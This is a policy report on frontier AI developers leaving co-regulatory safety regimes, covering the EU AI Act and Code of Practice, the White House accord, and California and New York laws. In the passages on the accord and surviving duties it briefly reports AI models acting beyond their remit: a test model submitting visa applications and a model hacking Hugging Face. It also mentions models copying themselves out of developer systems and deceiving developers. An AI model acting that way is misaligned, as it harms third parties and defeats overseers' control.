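# What happens when a frontier AI developer leaves a co-regulatory safety regime

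## Co-regulation of frontier AI and the ways a developer can leave it

In co-regulation, a law sets duties, a code drafted with industry supplies the detail, and a public authority can enforce the law. The European Union governs general-purpose AI models this way. These models can do many different tasks, and they include the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The EU's AI Act sets out what their providers must do, and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code) gives one detailed way of doing it. Signing the Code is voluntary, so a developer can decline to sign, or sign and later leave. The Act still applies to that developer, and the regulator has to work out how to respond.

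Under direct regulation, a legislature or an agency writes the detailed rules. Under self-regulation, firms make commitments and police themselves, and no statute requires the same conduct. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, has had plenty of self-regulation. Developers made safety pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, and six companies signed the White House accord that Duball reported in September 2026 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Dropping such a pledge brings bad press and perhaps unhappy staff. But a company that drops the Code still answers to the European Commission, which can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the Act and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market (Soder and Prović, 2025, *From Code to Compliance*).

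The EU's institutions defined co-regulation and self-regulation in a 2003 agreement on law-making, which they replaced in 2016. According to the European Parliament's *Better law making. Interinstitutional agreement* (2003), co-regulation means that a legislative act entrusts recognised parties in the field, such as companies or non-governmental organisations, with achieving its objectives. In self-regulation, the same kinds of parties adopt common guidelines among themselves. The institutions ruled out both where fundamental rights or important political choices were at stake. Co-regulation of AI fits poorly with that earlier limit, but the AI Act keeps the duties themselves in the statute, and the Code gives providers only a method of meeting them and proving that they have done so.

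### How the Code came about and what it covers

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are deliberately broad. Soder and Prović write that specific rules go out of date before anyone applies them, while vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. European standards bodies would normally fill in the detail, but that can take years, and the duties were due to apply from 2 August 2025. So the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, ran a faster process. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for eleven months. More than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented in workshops and in writing, over four rounds. Industry had a large say in the text but did not draft it, so this is a looser kind of co-regulation than one where a trade association writes the code and a regulator approves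 it.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, in three chapters. The Transparency chapter contains three measures and a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter contains five measures, on matters such as how a provider crawls the web for training data and limits the risk of infringement. Both chapters correspond to Article 53 of the Act, which applies to all providers of general-purpose models. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the transparency duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the most advanced models, and the main test for now is whether training took more than 10²⁵ computational operations.

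The third chapter, Safety and Security, covers systemic-risk models, which also fall under Article 55. A provider that follows it first writes a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks, with thresholds fixed in advance. It then tests the model at set points in development, compares the results with the thresholds, and decides whether to go ahead, add safeguards or stop. It protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Around the time of release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model. It also sets up incident reporting, names the people responsible for risk, and in some circumstances brings in outside evaluators.

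Providers that sign the Code mostly gain easier dealings with the regulator. According to the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. When it invited signatures in July 2025, the Commission described signing as a signal of intent to adhere and promised signatories that enforcement would focus on whether they keep to the Code. Providers that don't sign have to prove compliance by what the Act calls alternative adequate means. UK government guidance on alternatives to traditional regulation likewise lists regulatory relief among the financial incentives that can draw firms into a scheme and keep them compliant.

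According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them through requests for information, access to models or recalls until a year later. Mätzler, who acts as a representative for providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reads them as a sign that the Office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way.

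### Who has signed, and who has left

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August that the first list of signatories had 26 companies. By 3 February 2026 the count had reached 29, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026). The list that the European Commission still had online in April also had 29, made up of 28 full signatories and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

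By September the list had shrunk to 21 full signatories plus xAI. Eight names no longer appeared (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing), and one, AI Studio Delta, was new. The European Commission was already showing the shorter list on 1 August 2026, the day before its enforcement powers began.

The European Commission has not said why the eight small firms are no longer on the list, and at least three explanations fit the dates. The firms may have withdrawn before fines took effect. The Commission may have removed them before enforcement began because they neither provide a general-purpose model nor plan to, and only actual or potential providers may sign. Or some of the firms may still be signatories but have asked not to be listed, since the Commission undertakes in its questions and answers on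 signing to list only those that agree. None of the eight is known for a frontier model, so even if all of them did withdraw, their withdrawal would be a poor guide to what a large developer might do.

By early December 2026, there were no reports of a frontier developer formally withdrawing from the Code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the signatory list in April and were still on it on 9 September. Neither version included Meta, which refused to sign, or DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models. A very recent withdrawal could have gone unnoticed, though a large developer would find it hard to keep one quiet for long.

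### Five acts that look alike from a distance

People tend to say that a company has "left" or "rejected" the Code when it has done one of several quite different things.

The simplest way to leave is refusal, where the developer never signs. Meta refused openly. DeepSeek simply has not signed, which may reflect a decision or a lack of interest.

Partial signature means signing some chapters and not others. xAI did this, complaining that the copyright provisions were an over-reach (The Star, 2025). According to the Commission's answers, a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the easier way to prove compliance for that chapter but keeps it for the rest. Firms with no systemic-risk model may also sign the safety chapter, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many frontier models the chapter covers.

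Only a developer that has signed can formally withdraw. The Commission lets signatories withdraw their signatures at any time. Its one-sentence answer on withdrawal mentions no notice period, duty to give reasons or penalty.

Silent non-performance is the hardest kind of exit to spot. The developer remains a signatory but stops meeting some of its commitments, for example by skipping an evaluation or sending the AI Office a much thinner report than before. The Commission said that a signatory which had not implemented everything immediately would not necessarily have broken its commitments, and that the AI Office would assume good faith and help. It gave cybersecurity as an example of work that takes time. The Commission made this allowance because the Code was brand new, a reason that is weaker seventeen months after publication. But it set no end date, so a regulator who suspects non-performance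 must first show that the work has stopped and is not merely late.

Last, market withdrawal means that a developer stops offering a model or feature in the EU. A company can do this and remain a signatory to the Code, or it can withdraw its signature and keep selling all its current products.

"Exit" from here on means formal withdrawal or silent non-performance. Nobody has reported a formal withdrawal by a frontier developer, and silent non-performance is difficult to observe, so refusal is the nearest evidence. It is imperfect because a company that refused in July 2025 did so more than a year before anyone could enforce the Act against it, and had never given the AI Office anything under the Code. When a company leaves later, the AI Office already holds its framework and model reports, knows roughly what it used to do, and can ask what has changed. In that respect a leaver is easier to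 supervise than a refuser. It is also more worrying, because a company that tried the Code and gave it up presumably learned something about the burden of complying.

### Exit, voice, and the small number of firms

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of leaving in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can go elsewhere, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave gives a complaint force, but where leaving is easy, the people with the best-informed complaints tend to go first, and the organisation loses the criticism it most needs. In one of his examples, the most demanding customers of the Nigerian railways had switched to lorries, the state covered the losses, and the service stayed bad.

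Most frontier developers have so far chosen voice. Google, for example, signed the Code, and its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* said the final text was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first version and stated the company's remaining objections. Signatories can also raise such objections in the Signatory Taskforce, which they formed to help apply the Code coherently and which the AI Office chairs. The Commission has promised to share any update of the text with signatories for their consideration. A developer that leaves gives up at least some of this influence.

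Hirschman's scheme needs one adjustment here, because a developer that leaves the Code, unlike a customer who leaves a railway, is still subject to the AI Act, supervised by the AI Office and liable to fines. Leaving the Code is more like giving up a voice in the regime than exiting it. Only market withdrawal comes close to exit in his full sense, and even that frees a company only from future dealings with the regulator.

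Even so, one departure matters more here than it would in most industries, partly because there are so few firms. Soder and Prović report that the drafters expected the safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any time. They also cite an estimate of about 33 models above the computing threshold in mid-2025, and treat the difference as a sign that the chapter reaches further than its drafters intended. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the first figure counts companies and the second counts models, and a large developer has several. A scheme with ten members loses a tenth of its membership when one leaves. If that one is a leading developer, the scheme also loses the member most likely to meet a new danger first.

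The second reason is that developers know things about their own models that no outsider does, including what the models can do before release, which safeguards failed in testing, and how close the company came to its own thresholds. Soder and Prović argue that the documents produced under the Code would give the AI Office its first view into how frontier companies manage risk, and could become the first real record of which methods work. They also warn that the Office still has to build the expertise to use its powers. Until it does, it depends heavily on what companies tell it. The Commission says it expects to send more information requests to providers outside the Code because it will understand less about how they comply.

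The loss when a developer leaves should not be exaggerated, mainly because the AI Office can demand by law much of what a signatory would have handed over, and has been doing so since August 2026. But a regulator must already know a good deal to ask the right question, whereas a signatory's model report arrives even if nobody at the AI Office thought to ask about its contents.

According to the UK government's guidance, peer pressure encourages firms to join schemes where the industry is small, fairly uniform and interconnected. Frontier AI is small and interconnected. Peer pressure could presumably also encourage other firms to leave once a respected member does, although this claim is not in the guidance and no frontier developer has yet tested it.

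### When leaving pays

A developer deciding whether to stay is comparing costs, and a single inequality, the exit condition, sets out the comparison. The firm leaves when

> cost of the Code − cost of the other route > added expected enforcement cost + reputational loss

The left side is what the firm saves by leaving. The "other route" is how it would comply with the Act without the Code. The duties remain, so this route always has a cost, which includes the routine work of explaining the firm's own methods to the AI Office and answering the extra questions. On the right, expected enforcement cost is the chance of a penalty or an order multiplied by what it would cost the firm. Only the *added* cost counts, because a signatory can also break the Act and so already runs some risk. Reputational loss is the harm from customers, investors, staff and officials thinking less of the firm for leaving.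 Every term is the firm's own estimate of a yearly amount, so if its managers believe that the AI Office will never act, the enforcement term is close to zero, whatever the Office intends.

The running example is an invented developer with a worldwide turnover of €40bn a year, of which €8bn comes from the EU. Following the Code costs it €60m a year, and complying with the Act by another route would cost €40m, so leaving the Code would save it €20m a year. It leaves if it expects the added enforcement cost and reputational loss to total less than that, and otherwise stays.

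The €20m saving is small for this developer, at 0.05% of its worldwide turnover and 0.25% of its EU turnover, and a fairly modest cost of leaving would cancel it. If the other route also cost €60m, the firm would save nothing and would have no financial reason to leave, even if the regulator never fined anyone. A regulator can therefore discourage leaving by making it more expensive or by narrowing the saving. It can narrow the saving by making the Code cheaper to follow or by holding firms outside it to an equally demanding standard.

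The first year of the Code provides a rough test of this idea. Between August 2025 and August 2026 the Commission could not penalise anyone under these rules, so the enforcement term consisted entirely of expectations about later years. Most of the large Western developers signed anyway. Perhaps signing was little more burdensome than the alternative, since several already had safety frameworks that resembled the third chapter. They may also have cared about their reputation or been preparing for enforcement. The signatures alone don't show which reason applied. The reason matters because a firm that signed when the Code was easy to follow may reconsider if a revision makes it burdensome.

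The condition works a little differently for each of the five acts. A firm considering partial signature can do the calculation chapter by chapter, and may well find that leaving is worthwhile for copyright but not for safety. In silent non-performance, the firm's reputation suffers only if someone finds out, so quiet exit seems less damaging than open exit to a firm that expects weak monitoring. Market withdrawal needs a different calculation, because the hypothetical developer would risk €8bn of sales to avoid a bill of at most €60m.

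The inequality also omits some motives for leaving. A chief executive may leave at a loss because they dislike the Code on principle or want to please a government at home. Some of these motives can be counted under reputation, as a gain with one audience set against a loss with another. Others don't fit any of the terms, so a regulator who relies only on the inequality could still be surprised.

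## Establish which duties survive the exit

When a developer leaves, the regulator should first list the duties that still bind the developer. Those duties also determine the cost of the "other route" in the exit condition. The hypothetical developer's saving of €20m a year comes from where the Code goes further than the AI Act or prescribes a more expensive way of complying with it.

In the EU, a developer that leaves the Code has the same duties as before because, according to the European Commission, the Code does not add to or extend the Act's obligations. The developer is freed only from certain methods, deadlines and forms, though some of these matter a good deal.

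### Articles 53 and 55, duty by duty

Article 53 first requires the provider to document its model. The provider must write one set of documents for the AI Office, which can request it at any time, describing the model's architecture, training and testing, data, computing power and energy use. It must also give a second set, unprompted, to companies that build the model into their own products, covering the model's intended tasks, the technical requirements for integrating it and the training data. According to the European Commission, the provider must keep both sets current throughout the model's life. A developer that leaves the Code can stop using its standard form, but must still document most of the same information.

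The provider must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by detecting and respecting rightsholders' notices reserving their works from data mining. Signatories to the Code's copyright chapter undertake to do more, including taking steps to limit infringing output and providing a contact point for complaints. Those undertakings lapse on exit, but rightsholders can still sue under ordinary copyright law.

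The last main duty in Article 53 is to publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission published a template for it in July 2025. The template comes from the Act, not the Code, so a developer that leaves the Code must still publish the summary. xAI never signed the Code's copyright chapter, but it still owes both a copyright policy and the summary.

Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, under Article 54. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years after the model reaches the market.

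Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation.** The provider tests the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and the provider has to document it.
- **Risk mitigation.** The provider assesses and reduces systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from developing, releasing or using the model.
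- **Incident reporting.** The provider tracks serious incidents and reports them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and where appropriate to national authorities.
- **Cybersecurity.** The provider protects both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the computing threshold for systemic risk, or once it knows that the model will. In the notification, it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the Article 55 duties end when the provider hears of the decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A developer that wants to end its Article 55 duties and still sell its model in Europe has to win this argument, which would be hard for a leading model.

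### Where the Code goes further than the Act

The four duties in Article 55 are short and general, and most of the numbers and procedures are in the Code. For example, the Act requires a provider to report incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. Under the Code's safety chapter, a first report is due within two days of the provider learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. A developer that leaves the Code still has to report incidents, but it can argue about how much delay is undue.

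A provider that leaves the Code may also be able to dispute what counts as a serious incident. The Act defines one by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A theft of model weights that has not yet caused harm fits that definition poorly, although the Code makes the theft itself reportable. The provider would still have a duty to keep the model secure, and may well have breached that duty, but the AI Office could hear about the theft late or from somebody else. A regulator that wants early warning should therefore specifically ask departing providers to report thefts promptly.

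Under the Code, a signatory must have independent experts evaluate a systemic-risk model in addition to doing its own testing, unless, for instance, the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Article 55 requires evaluation but doesn't specify who performs it, and the Act's preamble mentions internal and external testing as alternatives. A developer that leaves the Code can therefore do all its testing in-house. The AI Office can still find out, because the technical documentation must describe any internal or external adversarial testing. Whether in-house testing is good enough depends on the developer's alternative adequate means of compliance, which the regulator has to assess separately.

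### Models from before August 2025

The inventory has to cover each model separately, because the Act gives older models more time. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025 comply with the Act.

Suppose the invented developer released Model A in Europe in March 2025 and Model B in February 2026, and leaves the Code on 1 December 2026. Every duty that applied to Model B before the exit still applies after it. For Model A, anything the developer had been doing under the Code becomes optional for eight months. This is the only real gap that leaving the Code opens in the EU's rules, though it closes on a known date and affects models that are ageing quickly.

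Product names are an unreliable guide to which deadline applies. In its guidelines, the Commission treats further work by the same provider after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. An updated Model A released under a new name could therefore arguably keep the later deadline, so the regulator should check when the underlying training run took place and when the model first reached the EU market.

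### The White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of Articles 53 and 55, but President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page pledge on 29 September 2026. Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Meta signed the pledge after refusing to sign the Code. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the Code, are not among the six.

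Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

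The accord carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described "commitments that are voluntary on behalf of the industry", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. But the accord's text leaves room for later legislation to codify the steps.

The accord now has an overseer. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which reports to the president and his chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton also runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until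 about 12 February 2027, by Gold's count, to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

In early December the six companies agreed to deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three steps due by 31 December 2026: forming the internal team, hiring the external auditor and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. They set no date by which an auditor must finish any work. The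 deadlines make a broken promise easier to spot, but a company that missed all of them would break no law.

### What would bind a company that left the accord

The most useful law that still applies after a developer leaves the regime is California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous year.

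A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, secures its unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects certain employees who report dangers, which could help expose a company that has quietly stopped fulfilling its duties. The state attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation.

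SB 53 mostly leaves the choice of safety measures to the developer but requires it to follow its own published framework, which can make a voluntary promise enforceable. If a signatory to the accord writes into its framework that an outside auditor will check its controls every year, California can enforce that commitment even after the developer leaves the accord. The same applies to a developer that leaves the EU Code after using one framework for both the Code and SB 53. This constraint is fairly weak, since the developer may rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. But it must still give its reasons publicly, which neither the Code nor the accord requires of a developer that leaves.

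New York's RAISE Act binds no one as of early December 2026, but it will add a second set of state duties on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite much of it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. The amended act follows SB 53 closely, with the same revenue threshold and a similar requirement to publish a framework, but it allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

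Both state acts and the law on deceptive statements apply whether or not a developer belongs to the accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has repeatedly pursued companies that still claimed to belong to Privacy Shield, a scheme for transferring personal data from the EU to the US, after their certification had lapsed. A developer that still advertised its independent audits after cancelling them would be in much the same position. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their frameworks. Securities law similarly protects investors from misleading statements, and has become more relevant now that Anthropic has issued a prospectus.

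All of these rules work far better against a company that quietly stops keeping its commitments than against one that openly withdraws. A company that announces its exit from the accord and removes the pledge from its website has misled nobody. It is also unclear how willing the FTC would be to bring a case. Duball noted that Trump left the FTC off a list of agencies that would deal with bad actors, but FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has since become a vice chair of the task force.

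### How the inventory goes wrong

The most likely error is to record a promise as a duty, especially when a government has endorsed it in stern language. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in October the task force told AI companies to report rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately. The task force's leaders added that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". They acted because an Anthropic test model had submitted visa applications.

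The nearest legal duty to report rogue behaviour is in SB 53, but it is owed to California and is much narrower. The critical safety incidents it covers mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A few stray visa applications probably don't qualify. If the inventory listed this as "must report rogue behaviour to the federal government", a regulator who relied on it would expect reports that a leaver could lawfully stop sending, and might threaten a penalty that doesn't exist. The early access that developers can give US security agencies before a launch is also voluntary and includes no power to block a model, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

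In Europe, the Code is voluntary, but a developer outside it is still regulated. People who conclude that such a developer is unregulated make the opposite mistake, which does more damage than the first because it leads an authority to give up powers it has.

Outdated versions of a law can also cause mistakes. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $30m. Amendments removed the ban and cut the penalties, but many summaries of the earlier version are still online. The state could amend the act again, and Congress or a court could displace either state law, so an inventory needs to be dated and checked against the current text of each law.

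The thresholds are also easy to confuse. The state laws start at ten times the computing power that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to build a leading model would have to meet every duty in Article 55, but that model would not trigger any duties under either state act.

Finally, an inventory limited to AI statutes will miss duties under general law. Duball reports that after an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a class action in San Francisco accused OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud statute. The plaintiffs cite SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence. OpenAI would face the computer-fraud claim whether or not it had signed up to a co-regulatory regime.

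As of early December 2026, the table shows which duties still apply to a developer that leaves both the Code and the accord but keeps selling its models.

| Regime | Duties that survive | What lapses | Who can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation, copyright policy, public training summary | The Code's standard form, complaints contact and measures on infringing output | European Commission, through the AI Office |
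| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | The Code's reporting deadlines, outside evaluators and model reports | European Commission, through the AI Office |
| EU AI Act, models on the market before 2 August 2025 | The same duties, but only from 2 August 2027 | Anything done under the Code, with no statutory replacement until then | European Commission, once the duties apply |
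| White House accord | None | All four layers of control and the dates attached to them | Nobody; the task force can only apply pressure |
| California SB 53 | Publishing and following a framework, model reports, incident reports, no misleading safety claims | Nothing, though the developer can rewrite its framework | California attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Nothing | New York attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
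| Law on deceptive statements | No misleading claims to consumers or investors | Nothing, though an open exit leaves little to enforce against | FTC, state attorneys general, securities regulators and investors |

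## Judge the developer's alternative route to compliance

A developer outside the Code still has to show the AI Office how it meets its duties. Under Article 55(2) of the AI Act (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*), the provider of a systemic-risk model can rely on an approved code of practice, comply with a European harmonised standard, or demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 53(4) offers the same options for documentation and copyright duties.

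### What each route gives

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It is the only one of the three routes that carries a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities must treat a provider that follows the standard as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a provider that followed a cybersecurity standard would still have to prove that its model evaluations were good enough.

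Signing the Code gives a developer something weaker. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in its safety chapter's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. At least in theory, a signatory could keep every commitment and still breach Article 55. For signatories, enforcement focuses on the Code, and any fine may be smaller because the European Commission (2025) can treat commitments that a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor.

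Alternative adequate means bring no advantage except freedom of method. The provider has to persuade the Commission, and the Act doesn't define "adequate".

No harmonised standard for these duties seems to exist yet, so developers choose between the Code and a method of their own. That should change, since the Act lets providers rely on a code only until a standard is published. If the standards bodies are late or do poor work, the Commission can write common specifications, which under Article 41 carry the same presumption of conformity as a standard. A developer that leaves the Code to follow a published standard will be in a stronger legal position, and the regulator has no reason to treat its departure as a defection.

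### What the AI Office expects from a developer outside the Code

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July 2025, set out what the Commission expects of a provider outside the Code. The provider has to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with the Code's, one by one. Besides the extra requests for information, the provider may get more requests for access to the model so that the AI Office can test it. These requests can come at any point in the model's life and cover every later modification.

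The same guidelines narrow one gap that leaving the Code would create. In them, the European Commission interprets the duty to report serious incidents as covering serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights and a model copying itself outside the developer's systems. A developer that didn't report a theft would be going against the Commission's stated view. The guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, though, and a court could adopt a narrower one.

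It is hard to tell whether signatories face fewer questions from the regulator than non-signatories, because no published figures compare the two groups. Signing doesn't prevent questions after something has gone wrong. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents. The difference matters because the €40m that the invented developer would pay for its alternative route includes the cost of answering extra questions.

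Signatories also get advice on what the Code means. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office told the Signatory Taskforce in July 2026 that a company could invoke a "marginal-risk" clause only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. These clauses let a company consider releasing a riskier model if competitors have already released unsafe ones. A developer outside the Code can read the public summary, but it wasn't part of the discussion and couldn't ask about its own clause.

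When a signatory leaves, the AI Office can check the gap analysis against the framework and model reports it already holds. Measures the company has dropped without replacing deserve attention first.

### A gap analysis of external evaluation

External evaluation makes a good test case because the Code is specific about it and the Act does not specify who does the testing. Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter (Samwald et al.), a signatory that finds no outside evaluators should be able to show that it searched in earnest, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory must then count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

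The Code also defines "independent" strictly. According to the glossary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an independent evaluator has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. Evaluators get access to the model's internal workings where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. These rules put the model in front of capable people who gain nothing from its release and have enough access and time to find what the company missed, and a substitute should do the same.

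Suppose the invented developer has left the Code and is preparing Model C for release. It wants to replace the outside evaluation of cyber-attack risk and is considering two proposals.

| | The Code | Checked in-house testing | Brief outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Qualified evaluators independent of the company | An in-house team that answers to the board's risk committee; a university laboratory reruns tests of its own choosing and adds some attacks | A consultancy that earns most of its income from the developer |
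| Access | Internal workings where appropriate, and the version with the fewest safeguards | The same, for both the team and the laboratory | The public product, with its safeguards on |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks | 30 business days for the team, 10 for the laboratory | 5 business days |
| Use of the results | The company weighs them before release | The laboratory reports to the committee before it decides | The report arrives a month after release |
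| Verdict | – | Adequate | Inadequate |

The in-house proposal should pass, though only narrowly. Its weak point is that the laboratory has only ten days, half of what the Code treats as appropriate. But the laboratory starts from working test code, which saves much of the time that building it would take. The laboratory also chooses which tests to repeat, so the in-house team has to run all of them carefully. If the developer also gives the AI Office its test data and code, it will be following one of the Code's suggestions for showing that results are reproducible.

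The outside test fails on every row, although it looks more like the Code because an external firm does all of it. Testing the public product for five days measures how well the safeguards hold up over that time, but reveals little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights. The consultancy has a reason to please its main client, and its report arrives after release, too late to affect that decision. The proposal would probably fail under Article 55 even if the Code had never existed, because testing like this isn't state of the art.

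The regulator's verdicts on these substitutes also affect the exit condition. Suppose the Code's version costs the developer €5m a year, the in-house proposal €3m and the brief outside test €0.5m. If the regulator accepts the in-house proposal, the developer saves €2m a year through greater efficiency, whereas accepting the brief outside test saves it €4.5m, mostly because it does less.

Real gap analyses will be harder to judge than this one. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still partly define safety and compliance by their own criteria, which makes comparison difficult. Each company decides what "safe" means, which result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and Martino Lena complains that nobody compels it to disclose these as decisions. The complaint is a little too strong for signatories, because the Code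 requires them to record their key decisions and their reasons for choosing a method, and to give this record to the AI Office on request. It applies fully to a developer outside the Code. The regulator should ask such a developer for the same record, because without it a gap analysis lists the tests but omits the judgement behind them.

### Meta's refusal and the claim that the Code exceeds the Act

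Meta announced its refusal on the day the guidelines came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. He also sided with a group of large European companies that had asked the Commission for a delay, and predicted that the overreach would hold back frontier AI in Europe.

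The Commission's own publications lend some support to the complaint about uncertainty. Under Commitment 8 of the safety chapter, signatories agree to divide responsibility for risk within the company, give the people responsible enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than fifteen months after the Code, is entirely about how to interpret this commitment.

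Kaplan is also right that the Code contains commitments the Act does not. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or fixed reporting deadlines, both of which the Code includes. It also does not mention three other commitments that signatories make. They estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, confirm their safety framework at least two weeks before release, and publish summaries of their framework and model reports where this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

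But the Act is supposed to work this way. Under Article 56, the drafters spell out measures and procedures for managing systemic risk, and a code that only repeated Article 55 would have been pointless. Much of the detail explains what words already in the Act mean. For a leading model, "state of the art" evaluation could reasonably include outside testing. It is harder to find any words in Article 55 that imply a requirement for a healthy risk culture.

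The Commission replies to such complaints that signing is voluntary, the Code adds nothing to the Act's duties, and a company may prove compliance another way if it accepts closer supervision. This is a good legal answer. Meta's argument is a reason not to sign, but it doesn't reduce Meta's duties under Article 55. If anything, it suggests that Meta's alternative route should be fairly easy, because a non-signatory can leave out whatever in the Code goes beyond the Act.

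### Whether a gap analysis makes the Code compulsory

A critic could answer that companies have no real choice in practice. If a company has to account for every difference from the Code, the Code becomes the standard even for those who rejected it. Mätzler's reading of the AI Office's first information requests is close to this concern.

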